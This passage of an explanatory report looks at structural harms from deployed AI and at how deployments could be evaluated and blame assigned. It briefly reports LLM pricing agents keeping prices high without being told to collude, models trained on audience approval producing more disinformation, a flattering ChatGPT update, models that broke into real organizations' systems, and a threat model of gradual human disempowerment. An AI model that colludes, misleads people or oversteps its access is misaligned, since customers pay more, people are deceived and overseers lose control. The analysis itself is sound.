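Competition could cause harm even if every seller's model were different and made no mistakes. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes experiments in which two AI agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. The researchers told each agent to maximize its firm's long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. The agents could communicate only through their prices. The competitive price, at which neither firm could gain by changing its price alone in a single round, was 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would have charged 1.92.

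Agents running on GPT-4 charged more than the competitive price under both sets of instructions tested. When told that lower prices usually sell more, they charged an average of 1.69. They charged more when warned instead against actions that "undermine profitability". In a 2026 repeat with GPT-5.2 and the second wording, the average price was 1.79, about 70 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

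The researchers also replaced some agents' written plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and those agents then charged more. So the aim of avoiding price wars seems to explain part of the result.

Fish and colleagues note that this could happen even if every seller acted in good faith. A cautious shopkeeper might ask the chatbot whether it would collude with other sellers, but ChatGPT answered no when the researchers asked it.

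Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested how much the outcome depends on how a seller sets up the agent. They used a market in which the cheaper of two identical products gets all the sales. In one setup, agents chose a price every round after reading the full history, including the rival's prices. In another, they updated their pricing every 25 or 50 rounds, using summaries of their own results. Consumers kept 15 percent of the gains from trade in the first setup and 95 percent in the second, and the same underlying model can produce both outcomes.

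The two setups also differed in their instructions, so Bichler and colleagues changed some features one at a time in a market with less similar products. Asking the agent for a range of possible prices with probabilities, instead of one price, made little difference. Either hiding the rival's price or summarizing the history cut the excess over the competitive price roughly in half. These effect sizes are rough because they ran each version only five times and the results varied widely.

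Hiding rivals' prices from agents isn't a reliable remedy either. In one run, an agent that couldn't see its rival's prices learned from its own sales that high prices were still profitable, because its rival kept charging them.

### Do high prices belong to the model, the instructions or the market?

Each answer has some support. The model matters, since most of the older pricing algorithms that Bichler and colleagues tested in the same market eventually reached competitive prices. The instructions matter, since changing a few lines moved GPT-4's prices. The information that a seller gives its agent matters too, perhaps most. The market also matters. In the setup with full price histories, markups were smaller when the cheaper seller got all the sales, although prices stayed above the competitive level.

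The information and the model interact to keep prices high, so the best explanation depends on which cases we compare. The information explains why prices are high with one setup and low with another, and the model partly explains why language models keep prices high where older algorithms didn't. We can explain both differences without finding a seller who did something wrong.

A trial at one shop could easily miss this harm. It would probably measure the shop's profit, and high prices would make the trial look like a success. Testing the agent against a single rival isn't enough, since it may undercut one rival and match another's high prices. Evaluators would need to put several sellers' agents in the same market and measure what customers pay.

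### Competing for customers and voters

Competition can also change the models. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions and used another AI model to check for false or harmful content.

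Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.7 percent to as much as 4.8 percent. The trained model beat the original in 57.5 percent of comparisons on this task. In Llama's sales pitches, misrepresentation rose from 2.3 to 2.6 percent, and real people preferred the trained model's pitches 56 percent of the time.

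The results don't show that success always requires dishonesty. Disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell from 7.8 to as little as 5.5 percent, even though the posts became more popular. Qwen's sales pitches misrepresented products more often after training but won hardly any more customers. El and Zou also used simulated audiences for nearly all the experiments, and real customers might punish a seller who misled them.

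As with the ChatGPT update that flattered its users, training for approval produced a model property with a structural cause. So, unlike with high prices and shared errors, testing one model can reveal this harm, and so can a trial at one company that checks whether the pitches are true. Neither test can show whether the problem would return. If misleading pitches attract more customers, a company that removes them may lose business to one that doesn't. But a company that knows its pitches are false and keeps using them is at fault, whatever its competitors do.

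### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas, Krueger and colleagues, makes the largest-scale version of the argument. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and cultures need people to create and spread ideas. If AI systems filled most of these roles more cheaply, institutions could run with less and less human participation and would have less reason to respond to what people want.

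Replacing people with AI could cause harm even if no single step is a mistake. A company that keeps its staff may lose to one that doesn't, and a government that insists on slower human officials may fall behind its rivals. Changes in business and government could also reinforce one another. Companies that depend less on workers could use their wealth to lobby for rules that favor further automation, and a government that collects little tax from wages has less reason to resist. Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could eventually lose control of its future this way, without any AI system seizing power.

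The main criticism is that people seem unlikely to lose influence gradually if AI systems do what they want. People would still own property and could still vote, and they could ask their AI advisers to warn them if they were losing influence and help them prevent it. On this view, the danger comes from misaligned AI or from a small group taking power, and the gradual process adds little to those more familiar risks.

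The pricing experiments suggest that two agents can each serve their own firm faithfully while customers pay more, so AI that is loyal to each user doesn't guarantee a good result for everyone. But customers can ask lawmakers to intervene, and AI might help them organize. The outcome depends largely on whether people notice the problem while they still have enough influence to act, and no experiment so far comes close to settling that.

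A trial at one company or government office would miss almost all of this harm. It might correctly find that AI processed applications faster, made fewer errors and satisfied the public. The loss of influence would appear only after many institutions had made the same change, when it might be hard to reverse.

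## What would it take to evaluate deployments as well as models?

It takes different methods and different people to test a model's answers, to watch patients act on them, and to measure the effect on a whole labor market. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divided this work into three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact.

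### Three layers of evaluation

The main example is misinformation. A capability test measures how often a model makes false statements. A study of human interaction tests whether people believe those statements, which can depend on who is reading and whether the product labels its output as AI-generated. At the systemic layer, researchers look for changes in public knowledge or trust in the news, which also depend on whether a country has good fact-checkers. Capability tests are mostly model-level evaluations, and the other two layers are deployment-level.

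The layers don't have to come in order. Before a release, psychologists can study how people react to persuasive text, and economists can study what similar technologies did to employment. Weidinger and colleagues gave developers the main responsibility for capability tests. They thought companies that build applications were best placed to study users, and that governments and other outside groups were best placed to study systemic effects.

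The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, also collected every safety evaluation of generative AI they knew of up to October 10, 2023. Most tested capabilities, and few studied users or society. Three-quarters dealt with text, although models could already produce convincing images and voices.

Later evidence suggests that developers still publish little even about the easier tests. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues read 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 sources published after release, mostly by outsiders. They scored how much detail each gave on subjects such as bias, privacy, environmental cost and the working conditions of people who label data, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for enough detail to understand the result. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

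Some of this gap probably comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for outside evaluations subject by subject, so they were bound to find studies that covered each one, while a developer's report scored zero on every subject it left out. The decline in individual companies' reporting is harder to explain this way. Meta described its bias tests in detail for Llama 1 and 2 but only vaguely for the latest model in the study, and developers' reporting on environmental costs fell significantly after the third quarter of 2023. One developer told the researchers that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

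Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out effects on users and society, so their study can't show whether deployment-level testing has grown. Companies may also run tests they don't publish. But if they often skip tests that can be run without knowing how people will use a model, they probably run few that require this knowledge.

### A hazard analysis of an invented school alarm

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a deployment-level method that can be used before a product is finished or has users. Nancy Leveson, whose work on system safety inspired the three layers, developed it to find dangerous interactions on paper.

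A school might connect its cameras to gun-detection software that sends each alert to a security officer's tablet. The officer can confirm the alert, cancel it or mute the camera that produced it. If the officer doesn't respond within 60 seconds, the software calls the police dispatcher, in case the officer is hurt or away.

The analysis begins with the *losses*, the outcomes everyone wants to avoid. In this case, the losses are that someone gets shot, or that police injure or terrify an innocent student. Analysts then name the *hazards*, states of the whole system that could lead to a loss in bad circumstances. One hazard is that an armed person is in the building and nobody who could respond knows it. Another is that police are looking for a gunman who doesn't exist. A detector's mistake is only one of several ways to reach either state.

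Next, analysts draw the *control structure*, which sets out who or what can take which actions and what information comes back.

| Controller | Actions | Information it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Detection software | Sends alerts; calls the dispatcher after 60 seconds | Camera images; the officer's responses |
| Security officer | Confirms or cancels alerts; mutes cameras | Pictures of possible guns; a list of open alerts |
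| Police dispatcher | Sends patrols or calls them back | The automatic call; phone calls from the school |
| Patrol officers | Stop and search people | Radio messages from the dispatcher |
| Principal | Sets staffing and rules | A monthly count of alerts |

The right-hand column already has gaps. If the officer cancels an alert after the automatic call, the dispatcher finds out only if somebody phones. The officer's list leaves out muted cameras, and the principal never learns how long they stayed muted.

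Analysts then look for *unsafe control actions*. For each action, they ask whether it could be dangerous to leave it out, to take it, to take it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Muting a camera can go wrong in all of these ways:

- During a rehearsal with prop rifles, failing to mute the theater camera could bring armed police to the play.
- Muting it means that nobody will get an alert if someone brings in a real gun.
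- Muting it a minute after the first prop appears may be too late to stop the automatic call.
- Leaving it muted after the rehearsal leaves the theater unprotected the next day.

The last step is to write *loss scenarios*, which explain how sensible people could take an unsafe action. In one scenario, the evening officer mutes the theater camera at 6 p.m. and goes home at 9. The next morning, another officer's tablet shows no open alerts, as it does on any quiet day, so nobody unmutes the camera. A student then carries a gun through the theater, and the school gets no warning.

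No accuracy test could have revealed this problem, because even a perfect detector's alerts would have reached nobody. The vendor could fix it once for every school it supplies by making muting expire after a few hours and listing muted cameras on the tablet.

In another scenario, the officer needs 40 seconds to judge an alert, and two false alerts arrive together. The officer cancels one after 40 seconds and the other after 80, which is 20 seconds after the software called the police. A more accurate detector would make simultaneous false alerts rarer, but its score wouldn't show that the time limit is too short for two alerts. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that human review can exist in name only when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. This officer has the authority to cancel both alerts but not enough time to judge them.

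STPA identifies how a harm could happen but doesn't estimate how often it will. It also depends on an accurate picture of who does what. At Kenwood, the decisive step was the principal's call to the resource officer, and an analyst working only from the district's written procedure might have left it out. The scenarios are therefore most useful as a list of things to test. For example, the school could mute a camera one evening and see whether anyone notices in the morning.

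### Testing the same products in three ways

In a pilot called ARIA, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compared model tests with more ordinary use. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organizations submitted seven applications for three tasks, which were planning a trip, planning a meal and discussing a TV series without spoilers. The tasks are harmless substitutes for more serious ones. A spoiler, for example, stands in for private or dangerous information that an AI system should withhold.

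NIST tested the applications with a fixed list of prompts, with red teaming, and by having people use them for everyday purposes and then answer a questionnaire. Annotators rated 508 conversations. NIST (2025) published example scores for three applications on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher scores mean more risk.

| | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Everyday use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
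| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, because their tasks differ. Within each row, the travel planner and the TV guide looked safer with the fixed prompts than in everyday use, while the meal planner looked riskier. All eight of the meal planner's prompts were about hamburgers and hot dogs for July 4. One was a request for them "the more raw, the better" and another was for someone with celiac disease, so the prompts were probably harder than most people's requests when planning dinner.

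But the columns don't measure quite the same thing. The score for fixed prompts averages annotators' answers to five questions, while the score for everyday use adds two questions and the users' own opinions. On the five shared questions alone, the everyday scores average about 2.1 for the travel planner, 2.9 for the TV guide and 2.8 for the meal planner. Each difference is still in the same direction, but the TV guide's gap shrinks from 2 points to about 0.6.

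The ratings were also uncertain. Before calibration, annotators answered "unable to determine" in 111 of the 741 cases where they had to decide whether an application had broken its rules. People who try out a meal planner for a study may also never cook the meal. The pilot is therefore better evidence that the choice of test can change a product's score than that any of these products is dangerous. NIST doesn't offer the pilot as a certificate of safety. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that future rounds will let agencies and industries adapt the scores to the risks they are willing to accept.

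### Deciding what to measure

NIST picked problems that could arise in many industries, but a railway or a hospital also needs to know about its own problems. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes a way to work out what matters in one setting before choosing tests. Evaluators interview staff and the people a system will affect, read the organization's documents and map how the work gets done. They then turn vague worries into things someone could observe.

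Their example is an imaginary rail company that wants AI to rank applicants for operations controller jobs. Recruiters can also question a chatbot about each candidate. One worry is that recruiters will rely on the tool too much. In the scenario the evaluators describe, recruiters have many applications and little time, so they come to trust the top of the list. To check whether this happens, the company would need to know how often recruiters override the ranking, in which direction, and whether they read the chatbot's summary before the application itself.

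The evaluators record all this in a short document called a Context Brief. The brief can prevent serious mistakes, although it doesn't measure anything itself. For instance, if the hiring software doesn't record overrides, a study six months later won't be able to count them. Even with those records, a low override rate would be ambiguous, because recruiters may follow a ranking out of habit or because it is good. To find out which, the company could secretly move a few weak test applications to the top and see whether recruiters object.

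Holmes and colleagues have not yet tried the method in a real deployment. They expect difficulties because many organizations lack the necessary skills and keep incomplete or outdated records. Interviews can fill some of the gaps, but employees may not want to describe the shortcuts they take.

### Panels of users

Schwartz also has a larger proposal, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026), who both helped write the plan for ARIA, describe a "testing sandbox" in which large panels of people would carry out realistic tasks with commercial AI products. Panel members would report what they did with the answers, including when they corrected them, ignored them or gave up. Software would run scripted conversations based on the same scenarios, so that researchers could compare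 a model's performance under ideal conditions with what people got from it.

FRAME would publish indicators of how much people use a product, how much extra checking it causes, how well it works for different groups, early signs of harm, its value to the organization, and its longer-term effects on society. Some of these indicators can contradict benchmark results. Schwartz and Waters cite a workplace study in which generative AI led employees to juggle more tasks and work more intensely instead of freeing up their time.

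If organizations shared the panels, each wouldn't have to recruit its own. They also wouldn't have to open their internal records, because FRAME would recreate their working conditions. But a recreation can include only what the organization knows and is willing to describe. A retired security officer reviewing alerts for a panel also knows that no student is in danger. FRAME would therefore test something between a model and a deployment, and the school would still need its own drill. Schwartz and Waters describe a plan and don't yet report trial results.

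### Following an input through connected systems

Both proposals focus on people using a product, but that product may contain software from several companies. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) argue that testing each part separately, or only the finished product, can miss how the parts affect one another.

In one example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another company's software classifies the combined text as a mental health crisis, so the chatbot's server adds a crisis plan and passes everything to a language model. The model writes a reply that would suit someone in crisis, and the employer receives a formal report, although the employee was just having an ordinary bad day.

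As in the hypothetical dosing error, testing the language model would reveal nothing wrong. Testing the whole chatbot might reveal the unnecessary report but not its cause. The companies involved also each know only part of the system. The classifier's maker may not know that a positive result triggers a report, and the employer may not know how the classifier treats messages about working late.

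Evaluators could send the same sentence through the chain with the database switched on and off, then with a stricter classifier, and count the reports. This works forward from an input, whereas STPA works backward from a loss. But the number of combinations grows quickly, and five components with four settings each already have 4⁵ = 1,024. Software testers often cover every pair of settings instead, which here takes only 16 tests. Those tests could still miss a fault that needs three particular settings at once. They also cover only a fixed set of components, whereas an AI agent that chooses its own tools may assemble a different chain each time.

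Neumann and Singh propose a research agenda but haven't tested it on a deployed product. The main practical obstacle may be that tracing an input requires several companies to share records they now keep private.

### Monitoring after release

Even a good trial can miss a rare harm. If a product causes no accidents in n independent uses, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. A trial with 1,000 uses and no accidents therefore rules out rates above roughly 3 in 1,000. At a tenth of that rate, a product with a million uses a day would cause 300 accidents a day.

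Monitoring can find such harms and detect changes that happen after testing ends, such as a software update or a new group of users. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, collected the views of about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Their list of things to monitor includes whether a system still works as intended, whether people can understand it, whether it resists attacks and how it affects society on a large scale. The experts agreed that monitoring is necessary, but validated methods are scarce and companies share little information about incidents. There is also no agreement on who should monitor, how often, or how much of the work to automate.

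In the invented school, a useful log would record how long each camera stayed muted, how long the officer took over each alert, and how many cancellations came after the software had called the police. It would also include near misses. If the officer cancels a false alert after 58 seconds, nobody gets hurt, but the school learns that its procedure barely works. Public incident records usually leave out near misses.

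The log should also count every alert, since five wrongful police calls in 50 alerts would be a much higher rate than five in 5,000. Records that nobody has examined yet can also be valuable. Anthropic searched the transcripts of old tests and found that its models had broken into real organizations' systems. But when a company runs a downloaded model on its own computers, the developer has no transcripts to search, and storing every conversation creates a privacy risk.

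Monitoring also detects harm only after someone has been exposed to it. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering ChatGPT update within days, but it had already reached the public. A deployer can limit the damage by deciding in advance what will make it stop. The school might switch off automatic calls after two late cancellations in a month, as long as an officer is always on duty to make them instead.

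### The case for testing mainly the model

Evaluators have good practical reasons to keep testing mainly the model. The most obvious is timing, since a developer has to decide whether to release a model before most of its deployments exist. But evaluators can still learn something about deployment before a general release. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing imagined applications, starting with the most dangerous, by working through the steps a user would take. STPA can also start from a plan, and a developer can release a product to a few hundred people first. None of these methods fully replaces a study of real use.

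Irreversible harms are a stronger reason to run model-level tests first. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, waiting for incident reports would be reckless, and a developer can't take back a model's parameters after publishing them. But deployments can cause irreversible harm too, for example if police shoot a student over a cancelled alert, so some deployment tests also have to come before launch.

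There are also far too many deployments to test them all, so evaluators can test a sample instead. Suppose a vendor runs drills at 30 schools chosen at random from a large number of customers. If one school in ten has a dangerous arrangement, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent. If only one in 100 does, the chance falls to 26 percent. Sampling is therefore a good way to find common problems, which the vendor may be able to fix for everyone, but it gives a school outside the sample little assurance about its own procedures. The schools also have to be chosen at random, because those that volunteer are probably more careful.

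Another worry is that field results are hard to repeat. Holmes and colleagues accept that benchmarks and simulations are easier to control, while field studies include more of what matters in practice. Repeatable tests let customers compare models and let outsiders check a developer's claims. But a repeatable result can still be a poor guide to practice, as the exam questions were in Bean and colleagues' trial of medical chatbots. Models' answers also vary, so evaluators run a test many times and average the results. They can do the same with people, though it costs much more.

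Developers also can't see or control most uses of their models. Reuel and colleagues give a similar reason for leaving deployments out of their study, which is that testing them requires knowledge developers often lack. This is a convincing reason for someone other than the developer to run the tests, but the tests are still needed. A school district, for example, knows who carries the tablet and who goes home at nine, and it can refuse to switch on the cameras until a drill has succeeded.

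Leaving everything to deployers would not work well, though. Few school districts employ anyone who can evaluate an AI system, and an official who has just bought one has little reason to look for its faults. The vendor could help by publishing its error rates, adding a button that sends a false alert for drills, and keeping logs that the district can read. An outside body could then check a sample of districts.

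How much testing is worthwhile depends on what could go wrong. A company that uses AI to draft newsletters may need only the developer's test results and a way for readers to complain. A school that connects a detector to armed police needs a drill before the system goes live and another whenever the software or the procedure changes.

### Who could run the missing tests

| Harm | What a model-level evaluation can show | What it can't show | Who could run the missing test |
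|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children | Whether the model refuses to make them, even under pressure | Whether a product's other image tools get around the refusal | The company that builds the product |
| Dangerous medical advice | How often the model is wrong when it has all the details | What patients leave out, and what they do with the answer | Hospitals or app makers, in trials with real users |
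| Armed response to a false alarm | How often the detector mistakes an object for a gun | Whether police still come after someone cancels the alert | The school district and local police, in a drill |
| Unfair selection of patients | How well the score predicts its label for each group | Whether the label reflects need, and who gets care | The hospital or independent researchers, using patient records |
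| Unwanted actions by an agent | How often it oversteps in the settings tested | What its permissions let it reach in a particular office | The company that deploys it, starting with limited access |
| Hacking and phishing | What the model can do and which requests it refuses | Who will misuse it, and how well the targets can defend themselves | Security agencies and likely targets, in simulated attacks |
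| Errors that grow between components | How the model responds to a given input | What other components add to the input or do with the output | The company that assembles the product, with its suppliers' records |
| Repeated rejection by many employers | One model's biases, and how similar its errors are to another's | How often the same person is turned away everywhere | Regulators or researchers with data from many employers |
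| High prices set by agents | Whether copies of a model keep prices high in a simulated market | What customers pay when real sellers use different agents | Competition authorities |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Which kinds of work a model can do | Whether institutions respond less to people as they need them less | Governments and social scientists, over many years |

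## Who is morally responsible when a harm comes from a structure?

A school district, its local police and the company that sold it a camera-based gun detector could each arrange a drill before the system goes live. If none of them does and police later handcuff an innocent student, the lack of a drill helps explain what happened, but it doesn't show who is to blame. The company may have assumed that the district would run one, the district may never have heard of such drills, and the police may have had no say in the purchase.

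An explanation identifies what made a difference to the outcome. Blaming someone also requires that they could have acted differently, knew enough to see why they should, and had no good excuse. A structural explanation is relevant to these conditions because it describes the options people had, but the same explanation can excuse one party and not another. If competition explains why most vendors skip a certain test, that is a fairly good excuse for a small vendor that the cost would have bankrupted, but a poor one for a large vendor that would have lost a week's profit.

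### Sandy's search for an apartment

In *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, Young (2003) tells the story of Sandy, a single mother who rents a run-down apartment in the city with her two children. She has to leave because a property company buys the building to turn it into condominiums. She works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall and spends more than three hours a day on buses. The few apartments near the mall are very expensive, and most of the suburban ones she could afford are on the other side of the city. She decides she needs a car. The waiting time for a housing subsidy is about two years. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom apartment 45 minutes' drive from work, but the landlord wants a deposit of three months' rent. She has spent her savings on the car and may now become homeless.

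Nobody in the story treats Sandy badly, and she has done nothing wrong herself. An agent at an apartment-finding service goes out of his way to help her, and the landlord's deposit is typical. Young calls Sandy's situation a *structural injustice*, a wrongful disadvantage that many people produce while acting within accepted rules. She denies that it is simply bad luck, like being struck by lightning, because a shortage of decent cheap housing is a predictable result of how people build, finance and regulate housing. Some city residents may realize that buying a renovated condominium helps push out tenants like Sandy, but none can say that their purchase made her landlord sell.

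### Liability and social connection

Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, contrasts two models of responsibility. Under the *liability model*, responsibility falls on the person or organization whose voluntary and informed action caused a harm, so that they can be punished or made to pay compensation. Under the *social connection model*, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust structure has a responsibility to help change it, including people who have done nothing wrong.

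Young's main example is the clothing industry. The American retailer J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, and its orders in the Philippines went through an importer, an exporter and a contractor before they reached the factories. A factory manager who hires thugs to beat workers is guilty of a crime, and Young wants the law to punish such people. But the pressure for low prices and quick delivery would remain, and she expects that two factories would open elsewhere for each one that closed.

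The social connection model differs from the liability model in five ways:

- It doesn't isolate the culprits. Convicting the manager does not clear the retailer or its customers.
- It questions conditions that people regard as normal. The liability model treats a harm as a departure from an acceptable background, but the background may itself be unjust.
- It looks mainly forward. The aim is to stop a continuing process, rather than to compensate for an event that is over.
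- Responsibility is shared. Each person bears some, but nobody can separate out the part of the injustice that they produced.
- People can fulfil it only by acting together, for example by campaigning for a new law.

Victims share this responsibility too. Garment workers, for example, have the strongest interest in better working conditions and know the most about them, though they may need help from people abroad if they can't organize safely at home. Saying that they share responsibility doesn't blame them, because on this model a person can be responsible without being at fault.

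The last of the five features doesn't hold for every structural harm, because one participant can sometimes do a great deal of good without waiting for the others. In the earlier example, ten employers share one hiring model, and all ten reject the same 100 of 1,000 qualified applicants. Suppose one employer switches to a model that is wrong just as often but whose errors are independent of the shared model's. If it hires everyone who passes, it would accept about 90 of those 100 people, and only about ten would still be rejected everywhere. The benefit would be smaller in practice because different models' errors overlap. The employer itself would gain nothing, because it would still turn away 100 qualified people.

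### How much should each party do?

If everyone in a structure is responsible for changing it, they need some way to decide how much each should do. In her 2003 lecture, Young suggested that people consider their connection to the injustice, their power, their privilege and their interest. In her unfinished last book, *Responsibility for Justice*, she replaced connection with collective ability. According to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, power means influence over the problem, and privilege matters because it makes it easier for people to change their behavior. Interest is what someone stands to gain from a solution, and collective ability is the capacity to organize with others.

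The table applies these four guides to the ten employers.

| | Power | Privilege | Interest | Collective ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can change the model for all ten employers and may be able to compare their results | Earns money from every employer that shares the model | Weak, unless customers or regulators complain | Can agree on tests with other developers |
| Employer (deployer) | Can switch models or have people review some rejections | Saves on recruiting staff | Moderate, since it loses good candidates | Can act through an industry association |
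| Regulator | Can demand records from all ten employers and set rules | Gains nothing from the model | Strong, if its job is to protect applicants | Can bring the other parties together |
| Recruiter (user) | Can question a rejection at one company | Saves time, but may risk a job by objecting | Mixed | Can act through a union or professional body |

Under the guides, the developer and the regulator have more to do than the recruiter, which seems right. The guides also show a problem with relying on rejected applicants, who have the strongest interest but can't organize if they don't know that the same model turned them down ten times. A regulator could give applicants more collective ability by making employers disclose which model they use.

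But Young's guides have no weights, so they don't settle who should act first when the developer wants employers to review more rejections by hand and the employers want the developer to vary the model. Both sides have power, and both benefit from the present arrangement. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Young left people some discretion over how much to do, partly because nobody can work on every injustice they are connected to. That discretion is reasonable for a shopper or a recruiter, but less satisfactory for a company deciding how much to spend on fixing its own product.

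### Blame for doing nothing

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's last book, objects that Young lets people off too easily. Suppose someone has a duty to work on a problem this year and does nothing, without excuse. By next year the failure is in the past, and she seems to be at fault for it. If nobody could be at fault for such a failure, it would be hard to see why the work was a duty.

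Young allowed that people may deserve criticism for doing too little, but she was wary of blame. She argued that people who feel accused become defensive and look for someone else to accuse. This is easy when a harm comes from a structure, because other people have also contributed to it. Such defensiveness is a good reason to be careful about when to voice blame, but it doesn't show that nobody deserves any.

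Nussbaum's objection is strongest when one party has a specific problem and the power to fix it. If the developer of the hiring model learns that the model shuts the same people out everywhere and does nothing for two years, the developer is to blame for doing nothing, even if it was not to blame for the original pattern. The objection is weaker against a recruiter who spends her spare time campaigning for cheaper housing instead of better hiring software, since she may have done her fair share by working on a different problem.

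The political theorist Maeve McKeown gives power a larger role by dividing structural injustice into three kinds, which *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) summarizes. An injustice is *pure* if it results from people acting in morally acceptable ways, with no intention to harm or exploit anyone. It is *avoidable* if powerful agents could change the structure but fail to do so. It is *deliberate* if those agents keep the structure unjust for their own gain. McKeown counts homelessness as avoidable, because rich states could end it, and sweatshops as deliberate, because multinational companies lobby governments to keep wages low. On this view, Sandy's government may be to blame even if her neighbors are not.

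Branford and Kraft apply the division to AI benchmarks. No single company created the race for high scores, and they assume most researchers want good tests. But most popular benchmarks for language models are in English, and several favor questions about men and Western places. Collecting data in other languages is expensive and does little to raise an English score, so developers have less reason to do it. People who speak those languages may then get worse models even though no one decided to neglect them. Researchers who work on these languages get less recognition, and smaller laboratories can't afford to compete.

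Although this resembles a pure structural injustice, Branford and Kraft call it avoidable because the harms are now foreseeable and the richest laboratories have enough influence to change how the field tests its models. They conclude that these laboratories bear a greater share of the responsibility for reform.

Whether the laboratories could change the system depends on the reform. Any large developer could pay for good tests in more languages and publish its results, so a failure to do that is avoidable. A developer that stopped advertising benchmark scores might lose customers to rivals that continued, so that reform may require an agreement among competitors. Some of the conduct that Branford and Kraft describe also fits the liability model better. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and agreed with its maker, Epoch AI, to keep the partnership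 secret until OpenAI announced a model that did well on it. The two organizations chose that secrecy and can be criticized for it directly, without reference to a structure.

### When an excuse is a good one

According to *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), people are morally responsible for a harm only if they helped cause it, could realistically have chosen not to, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. They deserve blame only if they also failed in a duty or showed too little care for others. Someone who contributed to a harm can therefore avoid blame by showing that they lacked control or knowledge, or that they took as much care as anyone could expect.

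Developers often blame harms on users who misuse their models. This is a good excuse for phishing emails that look just like marketing, but not for sexual images of children, because developers know people will ask for those and can train a model to refuse. The excuse also depends on when the developer had control. A company that has published a model's parameters can't withdraw them, so it may have no way to stop an attack a year later. But if it could have foreseen such attacks, it is responsible for the decision to publish.

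Developers may also say that a customer used the model in the wrong context. This defense works if the developer explained what the model was for and the customer ignored the explanation, as might happen if a clinic used an insurer's budgeting software to ration care. The defense is much weaker for the health algorithm that predicted cost instead of need, because hospitals bought that product to choose patients for extra care.

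Deployers can in turn blame the model. A hospital has a good excuse if the vendor concealed an error rate that ordinary checks would not have revealed, but a poor one if it never asked, because people can be to blame for their own ignorance. An incident also makes ignorance harder to claim afterward. Before October 2025, Baltimore County's school officials might have said that they never imagined police handcuffing students after a cancelled alert, but they could not say this about a later incident of the same kind.

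Both sides can say they had no power to refuse. Young takes this excuse seriously for small clothing factories, which often operate close to bankruptcy and would lose their orders if they alone raised wages. An employee may likewise have to use an AI tool or lose a job. For a company with plenty of money, refusing to release or buy a product usually means lower profits, which is a much weaker excuse. Competition is also a poor excuse for hiding a known defect, because a company that can't afford to fix it can usually still warn people.

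### The person nearest the accident

When powerful parties escape blame, it often falls on the person who was operating the system. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, because they can absorb the blame for the failure of a whole system as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

Porter and colleagues discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber had put a safety driver in the car to watch the road and take over if necessary. She pleaded guilty to endangerment and was the only party to face criminal punishment, although the engineering and the company's safety culture had also failed. Porter and colleagues think she was negligent, so they see the unfairness in how little happened to anyone else.

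They also suggest four questions to ask about any job that makes a person the last safeguard:

- Are the duties clear?
- Do they suit the context?
- Can someone carry them out with the time and support available?
- Are they compatible with the person's other duties?

By these standards, the principal's role at Kenwood High School was badly designed. The rule was unclear, the cancellation was easy to miss, and a principal's general duty to protect students makes it hard to ignore a picture of a possible gun. The principal may still have made a mistake, but the people who designed the role made that mistake likely.

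Doctors who use AI recommendations are in a similar position. A hospital may expect the doctor to catch every error while encouraging staff to trust the software. Porter and colleagues cite a proposal that, until product liability law changes, hospitals use only AI tools that present information without recommending a treatment. This would make it harder to blame a doctor for following bad advice, but it would deprive patients of recommendations that are better than the doctor's own. Giving doctors enough time to disagree with the tool, and not punishing them for reasonably trusting it, would address the unfairness more directly.

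### Is responsibility a fixed quantity?

Arguments about excuses often assume that if the developer is more responsible, the deployer must be less so. Compensation works this way. If a court awards an injured student $100,000, the more the vendor pays, the less the school has to.

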